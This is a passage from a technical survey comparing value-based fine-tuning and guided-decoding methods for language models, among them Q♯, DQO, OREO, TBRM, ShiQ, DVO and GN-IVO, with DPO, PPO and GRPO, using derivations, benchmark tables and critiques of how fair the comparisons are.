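Zhou and colleagues also use this example to argue that average-value guidance can move further from the reference model than Q♯ does. Their proof leaves out part of the optimal policy's divergence. After choosing the second branch, that policy always takes an ending that the reference model takes only 5% of the time, which adds $\log 20$, or about 3. Average-value guidance therefore moves further only if the reference model takes the first branch less than one-twentieth as often as the second. The theory shows that soft values give the best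 balance of reward and divergence for a chosen $\beta$, not that they generally give both a higher reward and a smaller divergence.

Q♯ learns soft values without using one estimate as the target for another. Because adding a token has only one possible result, the soft value has a direct formula:

$$V(s)=\beta\log\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[e^{R/\beta}\mid s\big].$$

The reference model can finish an answer from any prefix, and the network learns to predict the distribution of the final scores. If answers are scored only as right or wrong, the network only has to predict the probability $p$ that the reference model's answer will be right, and the soft value is $\beta\log(pe^{1/\beta}+1-p)$. For prefix A, $p=0.5$ gives 0.83. The same network works for any $\beta$, because $\beta$ is used only to convert the prediction into a value.

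This conversion is sensitive to errors in small probabilities. At $\beta=0.1$, the paper's default, a token with a 1% chance of leading to success gets nearly ten times the weight of one with a 0.1% chance. A network can easily give both tokens similar estimates, since almost every training example ends in failure in both cases.

Training alternates between collecting data and updating the network. The guided model writes the beginning of an answer, and the unguided reference model finishes it from a random point. The network therefore trains on prefixes that the guided model wrote, which addresses the coverage problem that DVPO faces with fixed data. Zhou and colleagues ran two rounds and saw no major improvement after that.

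The experiments used a 1-billion-parameter network to guide 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 models. The tests were GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and 500 competition problems from MATH.

| Model | Test | Accuracy without guidance (%) | Average values (%) | Q♯ (%) | KL, average values | KL, Q♯ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | GSM8K | 69.1 | 77.8 | 78.4 | 6.39 | 2.65 |
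| Llama 3 8B | MATH | 25.4 | 24.9 | 27.1 | 15.27 | 7.14 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | GSM8K | 82.9 | 84.5 | 85.1 | 7.43 | 3.67 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | MATH | 43.9 | 45.3 | 46.7 | 26.80 | 8.69 |

Q♯ reached slightly higher accuracy with less than half the divergence in every case. But the gain in accuracy may not come from the soft values, because Zhou and colleagues describe the earlier methods as also using a fixed dataset and a squared-error loss. In their ablations of Q♯, accuracy fell by 0.9 to 2.0 points with a squared-error loss and by 1.1 to 1.2 points without the second round. These drops are about as large as Q♯'s lead over average values.

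A small value network can also guide a much larger model. The 1-billion-parameter network raised the accuracy of Llama 3.1 70B on MATH from 60.6% to 63.1%, and a 3-billion-parameter network raised it to 64.1%.

Zhou and colleagues compared Q♯ with DPO only on a synthetic task. Several paths lead out from the centre of a graph, and the model has to write the one that reaches a given goal. Ordinary pretraining teaches it to pick a first step at random and follow that path to the end, so with five paths it succeeds one time in five. Q♯ almost completely corrected this. REINFORCE, a basic policy-gradient method, did no better than random choice, and DPO's success rate fell to 0% because it lowered the probability of both the preferred and the rejected paths. Average-value guidance did about as well as Q♯, so the advantage on this task comes from the separate value network rather than from soft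 values. The experiment did not include PPO.

### DQO and OREO: a policy and a value network

Direct Q-function Optimization (DQO) and Offline Reasoning Optimization (OREO) change the language model's own weights, using answers that an earlier version of the model has already written. Ji, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Multi-Step Reasoning Abilities of Language Models through Direct Q-Function Optimization*, start from soft actor-critic, a standard algorithm that trains a policy, a value network and an action-value network. DQO removes the action-value network by writing it in terms of the other two:

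$$Q(s_t,a_t)=V_\phi(s_t)+\beta h_t.$$

The Bellman equation says that this should equal $r_t+V_\phi(s_{t+1})$. DQO trains on the squared difference:

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathbb{E}\Big[\big(V_\phi(s_t)+\beta h_t-r_t-V_\phi(s_{t+1})\big)^2\Big].$$

The policy changes $h_t$ and the value network changes $V_\phi$. If the whole answer counts as a single action, this becomes the DRO loss.

With one-step targets, the final score has to work its way back through the answer token by token, as in DVPO. Ji and colleagues therefore blend in longer returns, with a setting $\lambda$ that determines how much weight they get. At $\lambda=1$, the target uses the rest of the answer and its final score, without any later value estimate:

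$$\mathcal{L}=\mathbb{E}\Big[\big(V_\phi(s_t)+\beta(h_t+\dots+h_T)-R\big)^2\Big].$$

This setting worked best. Lowering $\lambda$ to 0.95 reduced a 7-billion-parameter Gemma model's accuracy on GSM8K from 64.5% to 60.2%. So although DQO starts from the one-step Bellman equation, its best version doesn't use one value estimate to train another.

OREO starts from the summed equation and reaches the same loss as DQO. When computing the gradient for one token, both methods hold the log-ratios of later tokens fixed. The remaining differences are small. OREO adds a KL penalty to stabilise training, while DQO weights each answer by how much more probable it is under the current policy than under the reference model, with the weight capped at about 2.7. In DQO's ablations, removing this weighting from the policy's loss lowered the GSM8K score by more than 3.8 points.

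$\lambda$ affects which tokens the loss penalises for a wrong answer. Suppose the value is 0.8 up to a mistake and 0.1 after it, and the final score is 0. At the start of training, when the log-ratios are zero, the one-step loss lowers the probability of the mistaken token with a strength of 0.7 and has no direct effect on most of the others. The loss at $\lambda=1$ lowers the probability of the mistaken token and every token before it with a strength of 0.8, and of every token after it with a strength of 0.1. The correct tokens before the mistake regain probability only if other answers with the same beginning succeed. The one-step loss is more precise if the value estimates are good, but the loss at $\lambda=1$ depends less on them.

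Joint training also has to turn average values into soft ones. In the two-prefix example, a value network trained only on the reference model's answers would start with a value of 0.5 for A. For the loss to be zero at that value, the policy would have to assign the good ending a probability of $0.5e^{2} \approx 3.7$, which is impossible. Only a value of 0.83 allows probabilities that add to one, so training gradually raises the estimate towards it.

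An example from Wang and colleagues suggests that training ends long before this process is complete. Their value network's estimate fell from 0.816 to 0.385 when a solution wrongly added \$50 and \$30. At OREO's setting of $\beta=0.03$, a true soft value of 0.385 would mean that the reference model would reach the right answer from there only about once in a billion attempts. The network's estimate is more plausible as an ordinary success rate.

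Wang and colleagues use the same example to compare the trained value network's values with those implied by the policy's log-ratios. *From r to Q* reads values from a DPO model in the same way. The implied values changed much less at the mistake than the network's did. On a harder problem, the network favoured the correct next step, but the implied values did not. Wang and colleagues suggest that the policy's output layer may be too limited to express the values. A simpler explanation is that the policy had not moved far enough from the reference model. To match the network's drop of 0.431, the policy would have to make the wrong step about 1.7 million times less likely than the reference model does.

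### Results for DQO and OREO

Both papers labelled the model's answers to mathematics problems as right or wrong. DPO trained on pairs of one right and one wrong answer to the same problem, while rejection sampling trained only on the right answers. The table gives accuracy in per cent. The DQO results are for when the model always picks its most probable next token.

| Method and model | Test | Before training | Rejection sampling | DPO | OREO or DQO |
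|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OREO, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | GSM8K | 73.5 | 74.9 | 74.4 | 77.3 |
| | MATH | 47.5 | 50.3 | 49.2 | 52.5 |
| OREO, DeepSeekMath-7B | GSM8K | 82.9 | 83.6 | 82.4 | 85.9 |
| | MATH | 46.8 | 47.2 | 47.2 | 49.2 |
| DQO, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | GSM8K | 76.6 | 82.0 | 82.0 | 83.0 |
| | MATH | 58.6 | 71.4 | 68.2 | 74.2 |
| DQO, Gemma 1.1 7B | GSM8K | 39.7 | 53.6 | 63.5 | 64.5 |
| | MATH | 17.0 | 21.7 | 23.2 | 24.9 |

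OREO and DQO beat DPO in all eight comparisons, by 1.0 to 6.1 points. Part of the advantage may come from the data. DPO cannot use a problem whose answers were all right or all wrong, and Ji and colleagues' training sets contained many such problems.

DRO is a better test of whether token-level values help, since it needs no pairs and learns one value per prompt. On MATH, it came within 0.3 points of DQO with Gemma but was 7.3 points behind with Qwen. Ji and colleagues had first trained the Qwen model to write long solutions, and a single value per prompt probably gives less guidance as answers get longer. Wang and colleagues found a similar pattern when they changed only OREO's policy loss. Applying it once per answer worked less well than applying it at every token, while applying it once per reasoning step worked about as well.

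OREO's largest lead over DPO was in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks, with a 2-billion-parameter MiniCPM model. In unfamiliar rooms, the model trained with OREO completed 79.1% of tasks, compared with 69.4% for DPO. In familiar rooms, it completed 80.7%, compared with 64.3% for DPO and 79.3% for rejection sampling. However, the OREO model was trained for three passes through the data and the DPO model for one, so the comparison favours OREO.

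The value network can also improve answers after training by choosing among possible next steps. Compared with no search, the widest search raised OREO's accuracy by a relative 11.4% on GSM8K and 17.9% on 500 MATH problems. The table doesn't include these gains because they require much more computation per answer.

Wang and colleagues also wrote their own version of DQO, because its code was not public. On Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, their version scored 75.1% on GSM8K and 49.4% on MATH, less than a point above DPO on each. Since OREO and DQO have nearly the same loss at $\lambda=1$, OREO's lead of 2 to 3 points probably comes from settings and implementation at least as much as from the method. Neither paper ran PPO, but the later GN-IVO study reports scores for OREO, PPO and DPO.

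### Storing the value in the policy's own logits

A separate value network takes up memory, but the policy's own logits can hold a value without affecting its next-token probabilities:

$$v_\theta(s)=\log\sum_a e^{\ell_\theta(s,a)},$$

where $\ell_\theta(s,a)$ is the logit for token $a$. TVKD read a value from this quantity in a DPO-trained teacher, although DPO doesn't determine it. Trajectory Bellman Residual Minimization (TBRM) and ShiQ instead include it in the loss, so that training does determine it.

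Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Trajectory Bellman Residual Minimization*, add up the violations of the Bellman equation over a whole answer and then square the total. The values between the first and last tokens cancel, which leaves

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{TBRM}}=\mathbb{E}\Big[\big(v_\theta(x)+h_{\pi_\theta}(x,y)-r(x,y)/\beta\big)^2\Big].$$

Apart from a constant factor, this is the DRO loss, with $\beta v_\theta(x)$ in place of the value network. TBRM therefore needs only one answer per prompt and no second trained model. But it lacks the token-level targets of DQO and OREO. Its gradient gives every token in an answer the same weight, except at the first position, where the logits also hold the prompt's value.

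Yuan and colleagues prove that TBRM can find a nearly optimal policy from another model's answers if the language model can represent the optimal action values and the data cover the relevant text. Their error bound depends on how well the data cover each partial answer and next token, rather than on the probability of whole answers. It therefore avoids the exponential growth with answer length that could arise because small differences in token probabilities multiply.

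In the experiments, TBRM trained on new answers from the current policy, as PPO and GRPO did, so they do not test learning from another model's answers. All three methods trained Qwen2.5-Math models for the same number of steps on about 17,400 competition problems. The table gives average percentage accuracy across six mathematics benchmarks.

| Model | Before training | PPO, 1 answer per prompt | TBRM, 1 answer | GRPO, 4 answers | TBRM, 4 answers |
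|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 23.8 | 32.9 | 33.8 | 34.6 | 35.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 25.8 | 41.9 | 42.9 | 44.1 | 45.4 |

TBRM's average score was 0.8 to 1.3 points higher than PPO's or GRPO's with the same number of answers per prompt. Results on individual benchmarks were less consistent. On AIME 2024, a set of 30 difficult problems, the 7-billion-parameter PPO model scored 25.4% and the TBRM model with one answer per prompt scored 24.1%. The published results don't include the spread across training runs, so it is hard to tell whether a difference of about one point would appear again if the models were retrained.

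TBRM's advantage over PPO is clearer in memory use and speed. In Yuan and colleagues' measurements with one answer per prompt, TBRM used a third less memory and ran 1.3 times as fast. At similar accuracy, it may therefore be the more efficient choice, though they did not compare it with DPO.

At the start of training, TBRM can change a policy that is already optimal. If every reward is zero and the policy equals the reference model, the policy is optimal and should not change. But $v_\theta(x)$ has whatever value pretraining left in the logits, so the loss is not zero and the gradient changes the model. *ShiQ* (Clavier, Grinsztajn and colleagues, 2025) identifies this problem in an earlier form of its own loss and solves it by subtracting the same quantity for the reference model, $v_{\text{ref}}$. This amounts to potential-based reward shaping, so it leaves the optimal policy unchanged.

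ShiQ, short for "shifted Q", also applies the equation at every token. For an answer with a single final score, its loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ShiQ}}=\mathbb{E}\bigg[\sum_t\Big(R-\beta(h_t+\dots+h_T)-\beta\big(v_\theta(s_t)-v_{\text{ref}}(s_t)\big)\Big)^2\bigg].$$

This equation is the same as OREO's, except that the change in the policy's logits replaces the value network. In the two-prefix example, training would raise $v_\theta$ after prefix A by 3.3, because $0.25\times3.3=0.83$. Removing the value network saves memory, but one set of weights now has to represent both the policy and its values, which may be a drawback.

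Clavier and colleagues first tested ShiQ on a five-by-five grid with a reward of 4 partway along and 3 at the end. ShiQ learned to collect both rewards, while DPO and Contrastive Policy Gradient (CoPG), which fits the reward scores of paired answers, learned only to reach the end.

They then trained a 7-billion-parameter Cohere model on existing answers from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. ShiQ and CoPG reached similar reward scores, and both did better than DPO and DRO. Unlike CoPG and DPO, ShiQ did not need paired answers. On BFCL-V3, a benchmark in which models call software functions over several turns, ShiQ earned more reward than CoPG and a multi-turn version of DPO. However, ShiQ was trained on the reward for each turn, while the other two were trained only on the total. The result shows that ShiQ can use this extra information, but not that it would still do better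 than the other two without it. Clavier and colleagues did not include PPO or GRPO in their comparisons.

### DVO: stepwise values from tree search

Direct Value Optimization (DVO), which is unrelated to DVPO, computes the values before it updates the policy. Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Value Optimization*, treat each reasoning step as one action. They estimate the value before and after the step, written $\hat V$, and train the policy to match the difference:

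$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DVO}}=\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\big(\beta h_t-(r_t+\hat V(s_{t+1})-\hat V(s_t))\big)^2\Big],$$

where $h_t$ is now the log-ratio of the whole step. If a step raises the estimated value by 0.1 and $\beta=0.25$, its target log-ratio is 0.4, so the policy should make it about 1.5 times as likely as the reference model does. Only the policy trains at this stage, so memory use is close to DPO's.

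Most of the experiments estimate values with Monte Carlo tree search. The model writes several possible next steps, extends the promising ones and checks the final answers. The search then passes the results back up the tree. Each partial solution gets the average result of the branches below it, weighted by how often the search visited each branch. DVO can also take its values from a network that predicts the final reward and stays frozen while the policy trains, as in DVPO.

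DVO's derivation uses soft values, but these estimates are averages. If the search explored both endings of prefix A equally, A's estimate would be 0.5 and B's 0.6. The loss would then train the policy to choose A about 40% of the time, the same mistake that Zhou and colleagues found in earlier guided decoding. In practice, tree search visits successful branches more often. If more than 60% of its visits to A took the good ending, A would have the higher estimate. A more thorough search can therefore bring the estimates closer to soft values, but how close depends on the search settings rather than on $\beta$.

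Three rounds of DVO raised Llama-3-8B-Instruct's accuracy from 74.6% to 80.6% on GSM8K, from 22.5% to 26.5% on MATH and from 23.5% to 27.9% on AGIEval-Math, a test outside the training data. Zhang and colleagues report that DVO also beat DPO and other offline methods at the same number of training steps. That count excludes the search, which ran for up to 80 iterations on each of 10,000 problems per round. The DPO baseline also drew its pairs from search results, so it needed a similar amount of computation. Unlike DVO's tree-search version, however, DPO can also train on existing pairs without any search.

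Preference-based Value Optimization, published at ICLR 2026, has a similar name to several of these methods. Its experiments use continuous control tasks, where actions are quantities such as the force at a robot's joint, so they provide no evidence about language models.

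## Comparing groups of answers to avoid a value network

OREO and DQO train a second network to estimate the value of an unfinished answer, while TBRM and ShiQ store that value in the policy's logits. Group-Normalized Implicit Value Optimization (GN-IVO) instead samples several answers to one prompt, cuts them off at the same point, and trains the policy on how the resulting prefixes compare. In *Group-Normalized Implicit Value Optimization for Language Models*, Choi, Jang and colleagues (2026) report that GN-IVO beat PPO, GRPO and an online version of DPO on most of their tests.

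### From prefix probabilities to a loss

The probability of a prefix $s$ is the total probability of all the complete answers that begin with it. Under the optimal policy, each of those answers has its reference probability times $e^{R/\beta}$, divided by $Z(x)$. Adding them up gives

$$\pi^*(s\mid x)=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(s\mid x)\,e^{V(s)/\beta}}{Z(x)},$$

where $V(s)$ is the soft value. In the two-token Canberra example, this gives "It's" a probability of $0.5\times e^{1.43}/3.46=0.61$, as before.

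Solving for the value gives

$$V(s)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(s\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(s\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x).$$

The optimal policy's probability ratio for a prefix therefore gives its soft value, up to a constant that all prefixes for the prompt share. DPO removes this constant by subtraction. GN-IVO removes it by dividing each ratio by the sum over a group of $K$ prefixes. Writing $\rho^*(s)$ for the ratio,

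$$\frac{e^{V(s_i)/\beta}}{\sum_j e^{V(s_j)/\beta}}=\frac{\rho^*(s_i)}{\sum_j\rho^*(s_j)}.$$

The soft values on the left are unknown. But $e^{V(s)/\beta}$ is the average of $e^{R/\beta}$ over the reference model's ways of finishing $s$, and each sampled answer provides one draw from that average. Cross-entropy is linear in its targets, so noisy targets are good enough if they are right on average. Replacing $\pi^*$ with the policy in training gives the loss:

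$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{GN-IVO}}=-\,\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{i=1}^{K}w_i\log\frac{\rho_\theta(s_i)}{\sum_j\rho_\theta(s_j)}\right],\qquad w_i=\frac{e^{R_i/\beta}}{\sum_j e^{R_j/\beta}}.$$

Here $\rho_\theta(s)=\pi_\theta(s\mid x)/\pi_{\text{old}}(s\mid x)$, and $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is a frozen copy of the policy from the previous iteration.

In each iteration, $\pi_{\text{old}}$ generates $K$ answers to each prompt and a reward function scores them. The algorithm picks a random cut-off $t$, keeps the first $t$ steps of every answer, and updates the policy using the loss. The updated policy becomes $\pi_{\text{old}}$ for the next iteration. A step is one token in chat and summarisation, and one labelled reasoning step in mathematics.

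The reference model is $\pi_{\text{old}}$, so it changes as the policy is updated. If every iteration reached its optimum, ten iterations would multiply each answer's original probability by $e^{10R/\beta}$ before normalisation, giving the same policy as the optimum under a KL penalty one-tenth as strong. Choi and colleagues therefore add a separate KL penalty that keeps the policy near the initial model.

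### An example with three answers

Suppose the policy writes three answers to a mathematics problem, one right and two wrong, and $\beta=0.5$. The right answer's exponentiated reward is $e^2=7.39$ and each wrong answer's is 1, so the target weights are 0.79, 0.11 and 0.11. The ratios below are invented and describe the first reasoning step of each answer after some training on this group.

| Answer | Reward | Target weight | Policy ratio | Predicted share | Target minus prediction |
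|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 1 | 0.79 | 1.2 | 0.40 | +0.39 |
| Wrong, first | 0 | 0.11 | 1.5 | 0.50 | −0.39 |
| Wrong, second | 0 | 0.11 | 0.3 | 0.10 | +0.01 |

The last column gives the direction and strength of the update. The update makes the right answer's opening more probable and the first wrong answer's opening less probable. It hardly changes the probability of the second wrong answer's opening, because the policy has already made that opening much less likely.

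GRPO would give these answers advantages of 1.41, −0.71 and −0.71, and apply each advantage to every token of its answer. It would keep lowering the probability of both wrong answers, with equal weight on each, until clipping stopped it.

### How much finer is the credit?

GN-IVO's advantage in this example depends on the ratios differing from one another. At the start of an iteration, $\pi_\theta$ and $\pi_{\text{old}}$ are identical, so every ratio is 1 and every predicted share is one third. The updates then have strengths of +0.45, −0.23 and −0.23, in the same two-to-one proportion as GRPO's advantages. The published algorithm makes only one gradient update before it replaces $\pi_{\text{old}}$. If the experiments followed it exactly, the ratios were always 1 when GN-IVO computed its gradient.

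In that case, GN-IVO raises or lowers the probability of all the steps in an answer together, as GRPO does. The steps differ mainly in weight, with early steps counting more because more of the possible cut-offs include them. Averaged over cut-offs, the steps of a four-step solution have weights of 1, 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25. If the only mistake is in the last step, the update lowers the probability of the correct first step with four times the weight it gives the last step.

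Correct openings can recover because they also appear in successful answers, but this is true of GRPO as well. Sullivan and Koller (2025), in *GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model*, prove that when answers in a group share an opening, GRPO in effect gives the shared tokens the average of those answers' advantages. The proof assumes one update per batch and a loss averaged over tokens. If the right answer and one wrong answer above had the same first step, that step's average advantage would be +0.35. Sullivan and Koller also found that shared openings were common when they trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model. Choi and colleagues' objection that GRPO credits all tokens equally therefore applies to a single answer but not to the combined update from a group.

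GN-IVO also weights prompts differently from GRPO. With eight answers per prompt and $\beta=0.5$, the gap between GN-IVO's updates for right and wrong answers is 3.7 times as large when one answer is right as when seven are, whereas GRPO's gap is the same in both cases. GN-IVO therefore learns more from rare successes, which could help on difficult problems whether or not it assigns credit to individual steps more accurately.

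### What the consistency theorem assumes

Choi and colleagues prove that minimising the group loss recovers the soft value of every prefix that the previous policy can generate, up to a constant that depends on the prompt and the cut-off. The constant is harmless because it cancels within each group. The theorem holds even for $K=2$, but it assumes unlimited data, a model that can represent any value function, and independent samples from the previous policy.

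However, the proof uses the raw weights $e^{R/\beta}$, whereas the implementation divides them by their sum within each group to stabilise training. This doesn't change the optimum for complete answers, but it does for prefixes, because the same prefix can lead to different rewards and the average of a ratio generally differs from the ratio of the averages.

Suppose $K=2$ and $\beta=0.5$. One prefix leads to a right answer half the time and the other never does. The raw weights average 4.19 for the first prefix and 1 for the second, which gives the correct difference in soft value, 0.72. The normalised weight of the better prefix is 0.88 when its answer is right and 0.5 when it is wrong, for an average of 0.69. The loss is then lowest at a difference of 0.40, so the better prefix gets little more than half the credit it should. A larger group reduces this bias, because the sum in the denominator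 varies less relative to its size.

Small groups also waste more prompts. If the policy solves a problem 5% of the time, every answer is wrong in 90% of groups of two and 44% of groups of 16. When all the rewards are equal, the weights are equal too, and the policy learns nothing from that prompt in the first update.

### The one-step variant and noise-contrastive alignment

Choi and colleagues also test a one-step variant that compares only complete answers. Its loss is the InfoNCA loss from Chen and colleagues, with the multiplier on the policy's log-ratios set to 1.

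The GN-IVO paper doesn't cite InfoNCA. *GVPO* (2025) is another earlier method that compares whole answers in groups. It fits the policy's implied rewards to the actual rewards after subtracting the group average from each. GN-IVO adds training on prefixes to InfoNCA's loss. It also samples new answers in every iteration, whereas Chen and colleagues trained on an existing dataset.

Comparing GN-IVO with its one-step variant therefore isolates the effect of the new part. The table shows average reward scores when the model always picks its most probable next token, and these scores are comparable only within a task.

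| Model | Task | One-step | Prefix-level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | Helpful assistant | 1.446 | 1.650 |
| | Summarisation | 2.148 | 2.418 |
| | Writing image prompts | 0.379 | 0.383 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | Helpful assistant | 2.562 | 3.370 |
| | Summarisation | 3.398 | 3.347 |
| | Writing image prompts | 0.371 | 0.384 |

Training on prefixes gave a higher score in five of the six comparisons. The largest gain was on the assistant task with Llama. Choi and colleagues attribute the one exception to the summaries being short. Each figure is the best test score from three training runs, so the smallest differences may be due to chance.

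The larger gains suggest that prefix-level training helps. This may be because it estimates values better, or only because it gives more weight to early tokens, which influence everything that follows. Training the one-step variant with the same declining weights would test the second explanation, but the paper doesn't include that run.

### Group size and temperature

Choi and colleagues varied the group size $K$ and $\beta$, which they call the temperature, using the Qwen model on the assistant task. Their conference slides compare group sizes of 2, 4, 8 and 16 over 500 iterations, and reward rose with group size for both GN-IVO and GRPO. Because the number of iterations was fixed, a run with $K=16$ generated eight times as many answers as one with $K=2$. The comparison therefore doesn't show whether larger groups are a better use of the same computation.

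GN-IVO's lead over GRPO was widest at $K=2$, which Choi and colleagues take as evidence that their method works well with small groups. But GRPO has a particular weakness at this group size. With only two answers, dividing by the standard deviation turns any difference in reward into the same pair of advantages, +1 and −1, so a trivial difference counts as much as a large one. GN-IVO's weights still reflect the size of the difference. This alone may explain the wide gap, without any contribution from prefix-level values.

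The ablation tested temperatures of 0.1, 0.2, 0.5 and 1.0, and the two lowest produced the highest rewards. In the three-answer example, the right answer's target weight is 0.58 at $\beta=1$ and more than 0.99 at $\beta=0.1$. A low temperature thus strengthens the reward signal relative to the separate KL penalty, so higher reward is expected. The ablation doesn't show how much further the policy moved from the initial model to get it.

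### Other ways to use values without a critic

Random Policy Valuation for Diverse Reasoning (ROVER), also published at ICLR 2026, is based on a theorem about a policy that picks every token uniformly at random. In *Random Policy Valuation is Enough for LLM Reasoning with Verifiable Rewards*, He, Ye and colleagues (2025) prove that always choosing the token with the highest action value under this random policy leads to a right answer, if one exists.

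The proof works because answers are either right or wrong. A token's action value is the probability that a random continuation from it ends in a right answer. As long as a right answer is reachable, at least one token has a value above zero, so choosing the token with the highest value keeps a right answer reachable. The argument fails with graded rewards. In the earlier two-prefix example, prefix B has the higher average value, but only prefix A can lead to the best ending.

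Estimating these values by sampling is impractical, since random tokens almost never form a correct solution. ROVER instead defines the action value as the log-ratio of the current policy to the previous one, times a temperature (1 by default). It trains this value towards the sum of the answer's reward minus the group average and the mean action value over all possible next tokens. At the start of each batch, all the action values are zero, so every token in an answer has the same target. The initial gradient is then an ordinary policy gradient with the group average as its baseline. The experiments therefore test a practical algorithm only loosely connected to the theorem.

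Across six mathematics benchmarks and one science benchmark, Qwen3-8B-Base averaged 48.4% after training with ROVER, 39.7% with GRPO and 38.2% with PPO. With the 4-billion-parameter model, ROVER's lead over GRPO was only 1.2 points. ROVER also preserved more variety. When the 8-billion-parameter model had 256 attempts at each problem in three recent competitions, its solve rate with ROVER was 16.8 percentage points higher than with the best baseline.

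*VIMPO* (Kang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) goes further than GN-IVO by giving each token its own advantage. This advantage is $\beta$ times the token's log-ratio, minus $\beta$ times the average log-ratio over the tokens the policy might have chosen at that point. One loss trains the sum of these advantages over an answer to match the answer's reward minus the group average. A PPO-style update then uses the individual advantages. VIMPO measures its log-ratios against the frozen initial model, so they don't reset to zero with each batch and tokens in the same answer can receive different credit. But a token's advantage reflects how far the policy has already moved towards that token, so the update may also reinforce earlier mistakes.

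With Qwen3-4B-Base, VIMPO averaged 39.5% on four mathematics benchmarks, compared with 37.4% for GRPO. When Kang and colleagues flipped a quarter of the training rewards at random, VIMPO averaged 35.9% after 200 steps and GRPO averaged 32.2%. They trained each model only once. They also did not compare VIMPO with PPO, so the results do not show whether VIMPO's token-level advantages are as useful as those from a well-trained critic.

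## Setting up a fair comparison with DPO and PPO

A new method may beat DPO because its loss is better, or because it used a better reward model, more recently generated answers or more careful tuning. The debate over PPO and DPO shows how much these other differences matter. In 2024, Xu and colleagues asked why DPO led academic benchmarks when, by their account, PPO had produced ChatGPT and Claude. They concluded that researchers had been running PPO with poor settings, and found that with better settings it beat DPO on dialogue, safety and programming.

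| Task and model | Measure | Before preference training | DPO | Iterative DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogue, Llama 2 7B | Reward score | 0.532 | 0.611 | 0.678 | 0.718 |
| Safety, Llama 2 7B | Safe answers (%) | 52.1 | 95.8 | 99.9 | 99.5 |
| | Helpfulness score | −2.12 | −2.86 | −2.96 | 1.69 |
| CodeContests, Code Llama 34B | Problems solved (%) | 15.2 | 0.0 | 3.2 | 22.4 |

Iterative DPO repeatedly samples new answers from the latest model, labels them with a reward model or program tests, and trains on the new pairs. On CodeContests, the model can make 1,000 attempts at each competition problem and submit ten of them. DPO scored zero there because the trained model wrote meaningless fragments of code. PPO's lead on the other tasks depends more on how the comparison was set up.

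### Start from the same model, pairs and reward model

All methods should start from the same fine-tuned model, and that model should already write answers like those in the preference data. If it doesn't, the comparison favours PPO and other methods that train on the model's own answers. DPO raises the probability of one answer relative to another, which teaches the model little if it would rarely write either one.

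Xu and colleagues tested this on APPS, another set of programming problems, by changing the reference model, which is normally also the starting model. With a 13-billion-parameter Code Llama without fine-tuning as the reference, DPO solved 0.24% of problems and PPO 13.8%. With a fine-tuned version, DPO solved 12.8% and PPO 15.1%.

The preference pairs should also be the same, but in the safety rows of the table they were not. PPO trained on all the pairs, while DPO trained only on those with one safe and one unsafe answer. The labels reflected helpfulness only when both answers were safe, so this filtering removed DPO's information about helpfulness. When Xu and colleagues filtered PPO's data in the same way, its helpfulness score fell to −8.04 and its safety rate to 94.9%, both below DPO's figures in the table. When both methods used all the pairs and the same starting model, PPO scored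 4.47 for helpfulness and 99.6% for safety, against −1.62 and 71.8% for DPO. PPO therefore had an advantage on the full data, but the table's helpfulness gap isn't a good measure of it.

Every method that uses a reward model should use the same one. A larger reward model, or one trained on extra data, favours PPO and most value-based methods over a DPO baseline that does not use its scores.

### Run DPO on human labels and on reward-model labels

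DPO can train on the original human labels or on pairs that the reward model has ranked. Using human labels tests DPO in its simplest form, but favours the new method if its reward model has learned from anything beyond those pairs. Ranking the pairs with the reward model gives DPO the same information, except for the size of the score gaps. Running both versions shows how much of the new method's advantage comes from its labels.

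*Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (2023) compares DPO with rejection sampling, which fine-tunes a model on its own highest-scoring answers. Rejection sampling consistently gave a better trade-off between reward and forgetting, but the paper acknowledges that the comparison was unfair because DPO doesn't optimise the reward directly.

Label quality also affects the result. In *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*, Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024) trained policies to match the differences between a reward model's scores, using the same form of loss as VCB. The policies did about as well as DPO on unbiased preference data and clearly better on biased data, especially when the method allowed for uncertainty about the reward model. A test on a single unbiased dataset could therefore miss a real advantage.

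### Separate fresh answers from the loss

PPO and GN-IVO have an advantage over DPO in its usual form because they generate new answers during training, which keeps their data up to date with the policy. In the dialogue test above, iterative DPO, which uses the same loss as DPO, closed about 63% of the gap between DPO and PPO. But it also replaced human labels with reward-model labels, so the new answers may not explain all of the improvement.

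In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, keeping the source of the labels the same while varying how often they updated the copy of the model that generated the answers. In the fixed-data runs, the starting model generated all the answers. A program checked the mathematics answers, and one reward model scored the chat answers. The table gives accuracy for the mathematics runs and length-corrected AlpacaEval 2 win rates under two judges for the chat runs.

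| Training | MATH500 (%) | AlpacaEval 2, GPT-4 Turbo as judge (%) | AlpacaEval 2, GPT-4o as judge (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.4 | 27.3 | 32.0 |
| DPO, fixed answers | 53.7 | 53.2 | 39.4 |
| DPO, writer updated every 10 steps | 57.2 | 81.6 | 61.1 |
| DPO, writer updated every step | 58.7 | 83.1 | 62.8 |
| GRPO, writer updated every step | 58.1 | 75.2 | 59.1 |

With GPT-4 Turbo as judge, training on fresh answers instead of fixed data raised DPO's win rate by 30 points. GRPO beat fixed-data DPO by 22 points but did worse than DPO with fresh answers, so a comparison with fixed-data DPO alone would have made reinforcement learning look better. The fresh answers didn't have to come from the latest version of the model. In mathematics, updating the model that generates answers every 100 steps gave 58.9%, though the same interval made chat training unstable.

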